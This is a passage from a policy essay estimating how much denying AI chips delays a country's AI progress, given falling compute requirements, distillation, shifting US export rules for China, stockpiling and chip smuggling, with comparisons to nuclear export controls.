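One way to estimate how quickly the compute needed falls is to choose a level of capability and track how much less training compute successive models use to reach it. Another is to use data from many models to fit an equation relating capability to training compute and date. Data for both methods is scarce because companies often keep their training compute secret.

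With an equation of this kind, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed in pretraining fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which covers more recent models, puts the fall at about sixfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. Comparing individual models in the same data gives a central estimate of about tenfold, with a range from 2 to 400. Such comparisons can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4's performance with about a fifth of the compute, about a month after Grok 4's release. Extending that rate to a full year would imply a gain of more than 200 million-fold.

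*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency rose about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models on benchmarks and adjusted for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with the 2024 estimate and Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold. The three figures are close, but they support one another less than they seem to, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, while the 2024 estimate is for training them.

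The highest of the prominent estimates comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* traces the least compute that any model had yet used to reach each of several capability levels, and averages the rates of decline. On this estimate, the compute needed halves every two months. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less compute. Scher's own overall guess is lower, at 20-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 200.

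Which estimate is most relevant to denial depends on how efficiently the capability was first developed. A denied party usually tries to match something another developer has already done, so it can use less compute by avoiding any waste in the first attempt. Scher's approach includes these savings and any from copying. But if the first developer was efficient, there is less waste to avoid, and the lower estimates are a better guide.

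Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency, including gains from post-training, grows tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One of Ho's estimates assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might therefore be as little as a ninth of that estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of two- to sixfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

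The table shows how long a tenfold cut in compute would delay a party at several of these rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Party's compute constant | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Growing 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 17 months | 13 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months |
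| 60-fold | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

The growth rates in the table are close to recent global and American figures. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A party cut off from the best chips would probably expand its compute more slowly than these companies.

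The choice of efficiency estimate matters most when compute stays constant. In that column the delay ranges from seven months to more than three years, compared with five to thirteen months in the last column, because a party whose compute is growing fast soon replaces what it lost, even if its methods don't improve.

If efficiency keeps improving, denying chips eventually stops working for any given capability. Ten thousand H100s could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about two months. If the compute needed kept falling threefold a year, a single H100 could train an equally capable model in the same time after about eight years, or after four years if it fell tenfold a year. Nobody knows whether the gains would continue that long. *The Closing Window* describes a similar case, in which someone could train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics chip, and concludes that controlling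 compute would then probably be infeasible.

### When the delay is longer or shorter

The formula applies when denial cuts a party's compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before. A supplier that keeps refusing to sell also slows the growth. Suppose a capability needs 100 times the compute a party has today, and the requirement falls threefold a year. If the party's compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it reaches the capability in about 1.8 years. If denial stops the growth completely, the party needs 4.2 years, a delay of 2.4 years even though it has lost none of its chips. For a capability that needs 10,000 times its present compute, the delay is 4.8 years. Sustained denial therefore delays distant capabilities more than near ones, an effect the formula leaves out.

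A developer with few chips can also shorten the delay by accepting a slower training run instead of waiting as long for better methods. The formula doesn't capture this because it compares runs of equal length. Suppose a run would take three months with all the chips. If the developer has a tenth of them and the compute needed falls threefold a year, it finishes soonest by waiting about 11 months and then training for another 11. It is then about 19 months late instead of 25. However, a run that long commits the developer to methods that others may improve on before it ends.

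The efficiency gains may also depend on how much compute is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), whose first author is also Gundlach, compared an LSTM with a modern Transformer at different sizes. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. On this evidence, the Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, when the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. Much of what earlier studies recorded as a steady flow of inventions could therefore have been two inventions whose benefits grew as developers scaled up.

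A party limited to small training runs would benefit less from such inventions. The gains would also slow for any fixed capability, because as the compute it requires falls, the developers who have yet to reach it train at smaller and smaller scales. But this rests on experiments of at most 10¹⁸ calculations, so the figure for 10²³ is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Ho adds that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale.

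Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect is small when companies measure progress over short periods. Davidson asks whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more chips, but the reasoning also applies to a party whose chip supply has stopped. In an example with invented numbers, a company's new methods are about three times as efficient as last year's if it trains with three times the compute, and 2.5 times as efficient if it trains with the same amount. With 2.5 instead of 3 in the formula, a tenfold cut delays a party with constant compute by about 2.5 years instead of 2.1.

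Developers also need chips to discover better methods. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Even the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu, which can learn from the leaders, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. An idea that works in a small test may fail in a large model, so a company without enough chips for large tests struggles to tell which ideas are good. Scarcity can also encourage invention, as it did with DeepSeek's memory-saving and training techniques, but Ho points out that organisations with plenty of compute developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

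This dependence may be growing as AI takes over more of the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. A company needs chips to run AI researchers, so a party denied chips would improve its methods more slowly. In the formula, denial would then reduce *a* as well as *b*, and the delay would be longer than the table shows. The party could avoid much of this slowdown if the leaders' new methods reached it quickly.

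### What better methods do for the leader

Better methods help leaders as well as followers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of better methods and cheaper hardware. The access effect is the fall in the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and the performance effect is the rise in the performance that a given budget buys. In 2017 training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. They add that the leaders' advantage grows if they also increase their spending faster than others or keep their best methods secret.

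Under the assumptions of the delay formula, the leader stays ahead by a constant amount of time. If two developers have equally good methods and their compute grows at the same rate, but the leader has *k* times as much, the follower reaches each capability ln(*k*)/(*a* + *b*) years after the leader. If the leader has ten times the compute, both developers' compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the gap is about 11 months. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year instead, the gap is about seven months. Faster improvement in methods therefore shortens the follower's wait, even though the leader still has ten times the compute.

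*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to extra compute shrink and that models with modest budgets will approach the performance of the best ones. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of a model's avoidable error. If the follower's error is 100, a leader with ten times the compute has an error of 70. After better methods and more chips have given both the equivalent of a thousand times more compute, their errors are about 34 and 24. The difference has fallen from 30 points to 10, so the same tenfold lead in compute gives a much smaller advantage.

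In this example the follower's model is nearly as good as the leader's, but the follower is still as many months behind. Whether the smaller gap in performance matters depends on the task. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect followers to catch up where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, which software has done with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s. They also note that a capability can appear abruptly while measured performance improves smoothly, and that in trading and other direct competition, a competitor with a small advantage can take most of the reward. A model with slightly lower error could find a serious software flaw that the other misses.

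Recent data do not show leading AI developers running out of useful things to do with compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, in which case the new rate could be temporary. The figures cannot show how much the compute requirement fell, because larger training runs and better methods both lower loss. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

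### Copied methods and distillation

A follower doesn't have to discover every improvement itself. Researchers change employers, companies publish papers, and a successful product shows competitors what is possible. Within seven months of Google DeepMind announcing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team used limited public information to build a similar system. It took about half as much compute but was less accurate. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, also had imitators within months, including DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up.

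Ho doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept working. Leaders also copy from followers, especially when followers publish their models. This objection applies to the gap between leader and follower. A better method still helps the follower reach a fixed capability sooner, whether or not it also helps the leader.

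Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, favours followers more clearly, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The follower's model learns from answers the leader's model has already produced, instead of finding good answers through compute-intensive trial and error. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the stronger model, which the follower doesn't have to supply when that model belongs to a competitor.

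Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives their scores, in per cent, on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each word.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
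|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half on AIME and GPQA. A developer that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants broad capabilities. Savings across many skills are harder to estimate. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of its training. From this and similar evidence, Ho guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold but probably not tenfold.

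By April 2026 Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax alone had allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each contained about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount DeepSeek used to distil R1. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Ho cites, thinks this much text could noticeably improve a model's post-training. But he also argues that distillation cannot account for everything such models do, because reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires developers to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning. Similarly, *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, credits Chinese companies with excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and treats distillation as a cheap way to close the last of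 the gap with the leaders.

If a follower would have distilled anyway, distillation lowers the compute requirement equally with and without denial, so the gap narrows but the delay stays the same. If the follower distils only because it is short of chips, the delay shrinks. For example, if the requirement falls threefold a year and compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a fourfold saving from distillation would cut the delay from about 11 months to about four. The delay could even disappear if distillation lowered the requirement so much that the follower's reduced stock of chips was enough as soon as the teacher model became available.

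Distillation cannot begin until the teacher model exists. It can help a follower match an existing capability, but Ho does not expect it to take anyone past the leader. A leader can also keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers. Sequoia Capital expects new enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive, but not to stop it where a state supports it.

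An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, saves a follower even more compute. The follower needs no training compute to obtain the model's capabilities, and can use it as the starting point for a better one. It still needs chips to run the model, and it depends on developers' decisions about what to release, which can change. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but had begun to move away from them by 2026, while several Chinese companies began releasing open models after DeepSeek-R1.

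### Leaked nuclear designs

Nuclear knowledge has leaked too. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge blueprints at Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, and used them to build Pakistan's plant. Such leaks can save years of development. Iraq began its centrifuge programme in 1987 and was testing a modified Urenco machine, with help from disaffected German engineers, before the Gulf War began in January 1991.

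Having centrifuge designs does not reduce the amount of enrichment a bomb requires. Iran received its first centrifuge designs and components from Khan's network in 1987, but it did not test its first complete cascade, of 164 machines, until April 2006. That cascade made only minute quantities of low-enriched uranium. Khan's network had also supplied a 15-page document on turning uranium into metal and machining it into hemispheres, a step towards a weapon. Even with the designs and this document, Iran still needed centrifuges to do the enrichment, about 5,000 SWU for one bomb.

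## Chips bought legally: stockpiles and changing rules

A country that acquires enough fissile material for a bomb can keep it almost indefinitely, and it will still be enough for a bomb whatever other countries build in the meantime. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has one of about 700 million years. Over a century, 8 kg of plutonium-239 loses about 23 grams to radioactive decay. Tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion in many designs, has a half-life of only 12 years, but a country can make more. Plutonium from power reactors also contains a short-lived isotope that turns into americium, which makes the metal more radioactive and harder to handle, but a country can remove the americium chemically.

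A mistake in supplying nuclear material is therefore close to permanent. If a supplier sells a country 25 kg of highly enriched uranium and regrets it ten years later, the country still has the uranium. Owners occasionally give such material up, as Kazakhstan did in 1994, when the United States bought about 600 kg left over from the Soviet Union and flew it to Tennessee.

### How a stock of chips ages

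Chips fail in use, so a stockpile slowly shrinks if its owner cannot buy replacements. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, roughly one chip in eleven would develop a fault each year, although a restart or a repair would fix some of these faults.

Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, does up to 312 trillion calculations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and draws 400 watts. The H100, released two years later, does about three times as many on 700 watts, or 1.8 times as many per watt. A company that can buy new chips will eventually scrap its old ones because new chips can do more with the same power and floor space, but a company that can't will keep the old ones running and pay the higher electricity bill.

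Most of the loss comes from the growth of chip stocks elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owned the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, or about a million, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. The table shows what would happen to a stock of one million H100-equivalents if its owners kept every chip working and added none, assuming the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales.

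| End of year | World total (millions of H100-equivalents) | Fixed stock (millions) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 2026 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 2027 | 125 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 2028 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% |

To keep a 5 per cent share until the end of 2028, the owners would have to add nearly 15 million H100-equivalents. Even if growth in the world's stock of chips slowed to a doubling each year, a fixed stock's share would fall to about 0.6 per cent by then. Chinese companies have kept adding both imported and domestic chips, but Epoch AI finds that their share has still declined.

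The falling share matters for the gap between China and the leaders. But the same stock becomes more useful each year for reaching a fixed capability, because better methods reduce the compute needed. If that compute falls threefold a year, a million chips can do after three years what would have taken 27 million at the start. So a stockpile helps a denied party match what others have already done, but does much less to keep it close to the leader.

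A supplier that sells chips by mistake can also recover more easily than one that sells fissile material. Chips that China bought in 2023 will be a tiny part of the world's compute by 2028, provided the supplier refuses to sell later generations. Chip denial therefore depends on maintaining restrictions year after year, and the United States has changed its restrictions repeatedly.

### What each rule let in

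The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the chip rules. Controls of this kind on China hardly existed a decade ago, according to Steinfeld's 2025 law review article, *Chips, China and Choke Points*. Each set of limits since 2022 has left some chips legal, and Nvidia has designed products to stay within the limits. The table compares the main products with the H100, which Nvidia has never been free to sell in China.

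| Chip | Legal to sell to China | Peak speed (H100 = 100%) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Link to other chips (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | No | 100% | 3.35 | 900 |
| A100 | Until autumn 2022 | 32% | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 32% | 2.0 | 400 |
| H800 | 2023, until October | 100% | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | Until April 2025, then under licence | 15% | 4.0 | 900 |
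| H200 | Under licence from December 2025 | 100% | 4.8 | 900 |

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks Nvidia offered the A800, and in 2023 it added the H800. These were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. Slower links make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but good engineers can partly work around them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after the United States had banned the chip.

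BIS closed this loophole in October 2023. It replaced the test of link speed with limits on total processing performance (TPP) and on performance for a given area of silicon, so that buyers could not get around the rule with many small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just below a threshold of 2,400. Its peak speed is less than a sixth of the H100's, but its memory is faster. Running a trained model often depends more on memory speed than on calculating speed, so the H20 was weak for training but good for serving users. Nvidia sold roughly a million H20s in 2024. By peak speed, they equal only about 150,000 H100s, but that figure understates their value for running models.

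The Biden administration tightened its controls further in its last weeks. The December 2024 rules added more than 140 organisations to a blacklist and restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, according to Steinfeld. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm reports that exporters could not be sure which parts still applied during the eighteen months in between.

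The US government changed its policy on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China twice in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that these sales needed a licence. Nvidia had already shipped $4.6 billion worth that quarter and could not deliver another $2.5 billion worth. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

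In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 matches the H100's peak speed and is more than six times as fast as the H20. Washington had banned the H800 in 2023 as too powerful, yet the H200 has the same calculating speed, faster memory and a full-speed link to other chips. Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell generation, remained banned.

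### Approved, but not delivered

Washington approved far more chips for sale to China in 2026 than arrived there. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that applicants had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. BIS granted the approvals within six months, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), and the four Chinese companies the committee singled out are all on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged military ties. If every approved chip were as fast as an H200, delivering them all would have nearly doubled the compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

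In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each, although Washington had cleared such companies to buy up to 100,000. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. That is about 4 per cent of what Chinese companies already owned.

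Nvidia's accounts suggest that the total may be higher. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company made $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. If all of that came from H200s at about $30,000 each, Nvidia sold 80,000 of them that quarter. But the figure may include other products, and Chinese customers may have put some of the chips outside the mainland, where Grunewald's estimate would not count them. Even 80,000 would be less than a tenth of the number approved.

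Beijing is the main reason for the shortfall. It wants Chinese companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers face less competition, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China approves imports case by case, much as Washington approves exports. Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December.

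So for much of 2026 China was short of H200s partly by its own choice. Any resulting delay was due to Beijing's industrial policy as well as American export rules. Beijing presumably accepts the shortage because it expects to need chips for decades and would rather not depend on a supplier that changes its terms every few months. A government hurrying to build its first bomb would have less reason to refuse usable uranium to support its own enrichment industry, since one delivery could be enough.

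### Buying before a rule takes effect

Chip rules usually come with some warning, because officials leak drafts, allies negotiate over them, and companies can see which products are likely to be restricted next. Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips by August 2023, two months before the rule that banned the A800 and H800, but they had scheduled most deliveries for 2024, too late to avoid the rule. In the first three months of 2025 they reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, again shortly before a restriction. Huawei similarly stockpiled finished chip dies and foreign memory.

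Chinese chipmakers did this on a larger scale with manufacturing equipment. The Netherlands announced in the first half of 2023 that ASML would need licences to export some of its more advanced lithography machines, but ASML could keep delivering many of them until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 49 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. The rush to beat the rules caused only part of this rise. China was also building many factories for older kinds of chip, and ASML had spare machines to sell while other customers were cutting back. Faisal reports that ASML now expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026.

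Chipmaking machines are better to stockpile than chips. A stock of chips is a fixed amount of compute, while a lithography machine helps make new chips every year, much as a centrifuge keeps enriching uranium. But the chips a machine can make fall further behind the best ones as it ages. The machine also needs spare parts and skilled servicing, which its foreign maker can withhold, whereas an owner of highly enriched uranium needs nothing more from the supplier. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would restrict both sales and servicing of the machines.

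Buyers of fissile material seldom get a chance to stockpile it before export rules tighten. The main suppliers have used common export control lists since the 1970s. Any large order for bomb-grade material would also raise an alarm, whereas an order for 100,000 AI chips looks like ordinary business.

### Why chip suppliers find it harder to refuse

Most AI chips go to civilian customers. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. There is almost no legitimate trade in bomb material. Power companies buy low-enriched uranium, and civilian demand for highly enriched uranium comes from a few research reactors and producers of medical isotopes. Refusing to sell bomb-grade uranium therefore costs a government almost nothing, while refusing to sell AI chips costs billions of dollars a year and draws objections from the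 seller.

Nvidia has lobbied hard to sell to China. In 2025, with the White House's support, it persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, an earlier attempt to restrict its exports, from the annual defence bill. According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks told Jensen Huang at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill and was now claiming to support it. PBS News used a similar accusation from Banks in its headline, *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026). Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of raising profits for years at the expense of national security and asking why the government had let him.

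Huang has long argued that Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia will build their software around Huawei's chips, and that the United States would then lose influence as well as sales. That could be true even though Nvidia profits from saying it. But Nvidia hardly needs China at the moment. Its revenue doubled in a year, and its forecast for the following quarter assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The US government now has a financial interest too, since it collects a quarter of the revenue from each H200 sale it approves.

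The law makes the rules easy to change. Congress exempted BIS from most of the procedures that slow down other agencies, such as publishing a draft and inviting comments, and courts rarely question decisions about national security, as Steinfeld explains. This let the Biden administration act quickly in 2022, and the Trump administration restrict the H20 in April 2025 and promise licences again in July. Still, Morrison Foerster says controls have generally expanded since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", and a further rule in November 2026 restricted renting chips abroad.

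Nuclear suppliers have also made exceptions. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with power reactors, and France contracted to build a reprocessing plant for Pakistan before withdrawing under American pressure. Those governments wanted the business, as Nvidia does. The largest exception came in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed its members to sell reactors and fuel to India. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the group had been formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. In return, India promised to separate its civil reactors from its weapons programme, open them to inspectors and continue its pause in nuclear testing. Critics argued that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs.

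The India waiver shows that commercial and diplomatic interests can override nuclear rules too, but it was much harder to obtain than a chip licence. President Bush agreed the deal with India in July 2005. Congress then had to change American law in 2006, all 45 governments then in the suppliers' group had to consent in September 2008, and Congress had to approve the final agreement the following month. The waiver covered reactors and fuel under inspection, not material for weapons. By contrast, the H20 went from banned to permitted in about three months on one government's decision. Because so few companies can make the best chips, that decision also settled whether China could buy them at all.

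### Fixing the limits in law

Congress is close to writing some of the chip limits into law. The main proposal is the AI Overwatch Act, which Senator Banks added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including it and related bills in the final version (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). McGuire expects Congress to pass three such measures by the end of the year (*After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026).

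The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The president could still grant licences for less powerful chips such as the H200, but Congress would have 30 days to block them. McGuire, who favours strict controls, values the ban mainly because it would stop this administration or the next from backing down. Another of the bills, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of exported chips.

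Eighteen months is short compared with American limits on nuclear exports, which have been in statute since the 1950s with no expiry date, but the chip market changes a lot in that time. At the present rate of growth, the world's AI compute would almost quadruple, and Nvidia had already begun shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, by November 2026. A Blackwell chip that reached China in mid-2028 would therefore do much less to close the gap than one that arrived today, though it would still shorten the delay to any capability that China had not yet reached.

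## Smuggled chips and smuggled nuclear goods

The estimate that Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 leaves out smuggled chips. A separate study, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by then, about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the high end, China would have got more compute from smugglers than from legal imports and its own factories combined. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

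### How to estimate an illegal trade

Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade. One estimate starts with diversion, when chips leave the legal supply chain outside China. For this estimate, it collected the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, those of the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of that.

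This total could be too high, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that China received between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It treats the reporting as a whole as about 80 per cent accurate.

The total could also be much too low, because most smuggling probably never becomes public. Epoch AI's central guess is that about 25 per cent has become public, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments. Its range for the rate is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote.

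A rough calculation shows how much the estimated total depends on the detection rate. Three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of those in the smaller cases come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and 80 per cent of that is about 153,000. If those 153,000 are a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is about 610,000. It rises to 1.5 million if they are a tenth and falls to 190,000 if they are four-fifths. Epoch AI's calculation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

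The other estimate, based on resale inside China, multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors of banned chips and the New York Times nearly 100, though their reporters spoke to only 25 and 11 of them, respectively. Some sold dozens of chips a month, and one described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for bigger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US was blocking H20 exports and, according to the Financial Times, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips. It then adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. The resulting median is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

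The two medians are fairly close, but both methods rely partly on the same few newspaper investigations and probably count some of the same chips. Epoch AI's final figure is an average of the two estimates, with more weight on the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the range but does not cancel errors common to both methods, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

Two earlier estimates were somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one for 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk made one for 2025. The table gives the medians in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the median for the total, because very high values are more likely than equally extreme low ones.

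| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the difference comes from the types of chip. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. The estimated numbers of chips are closer, at 378,000 and 466,000. This agreement is weaker evidence because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its resale model on the CNAS model.

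### Trade records and seizures

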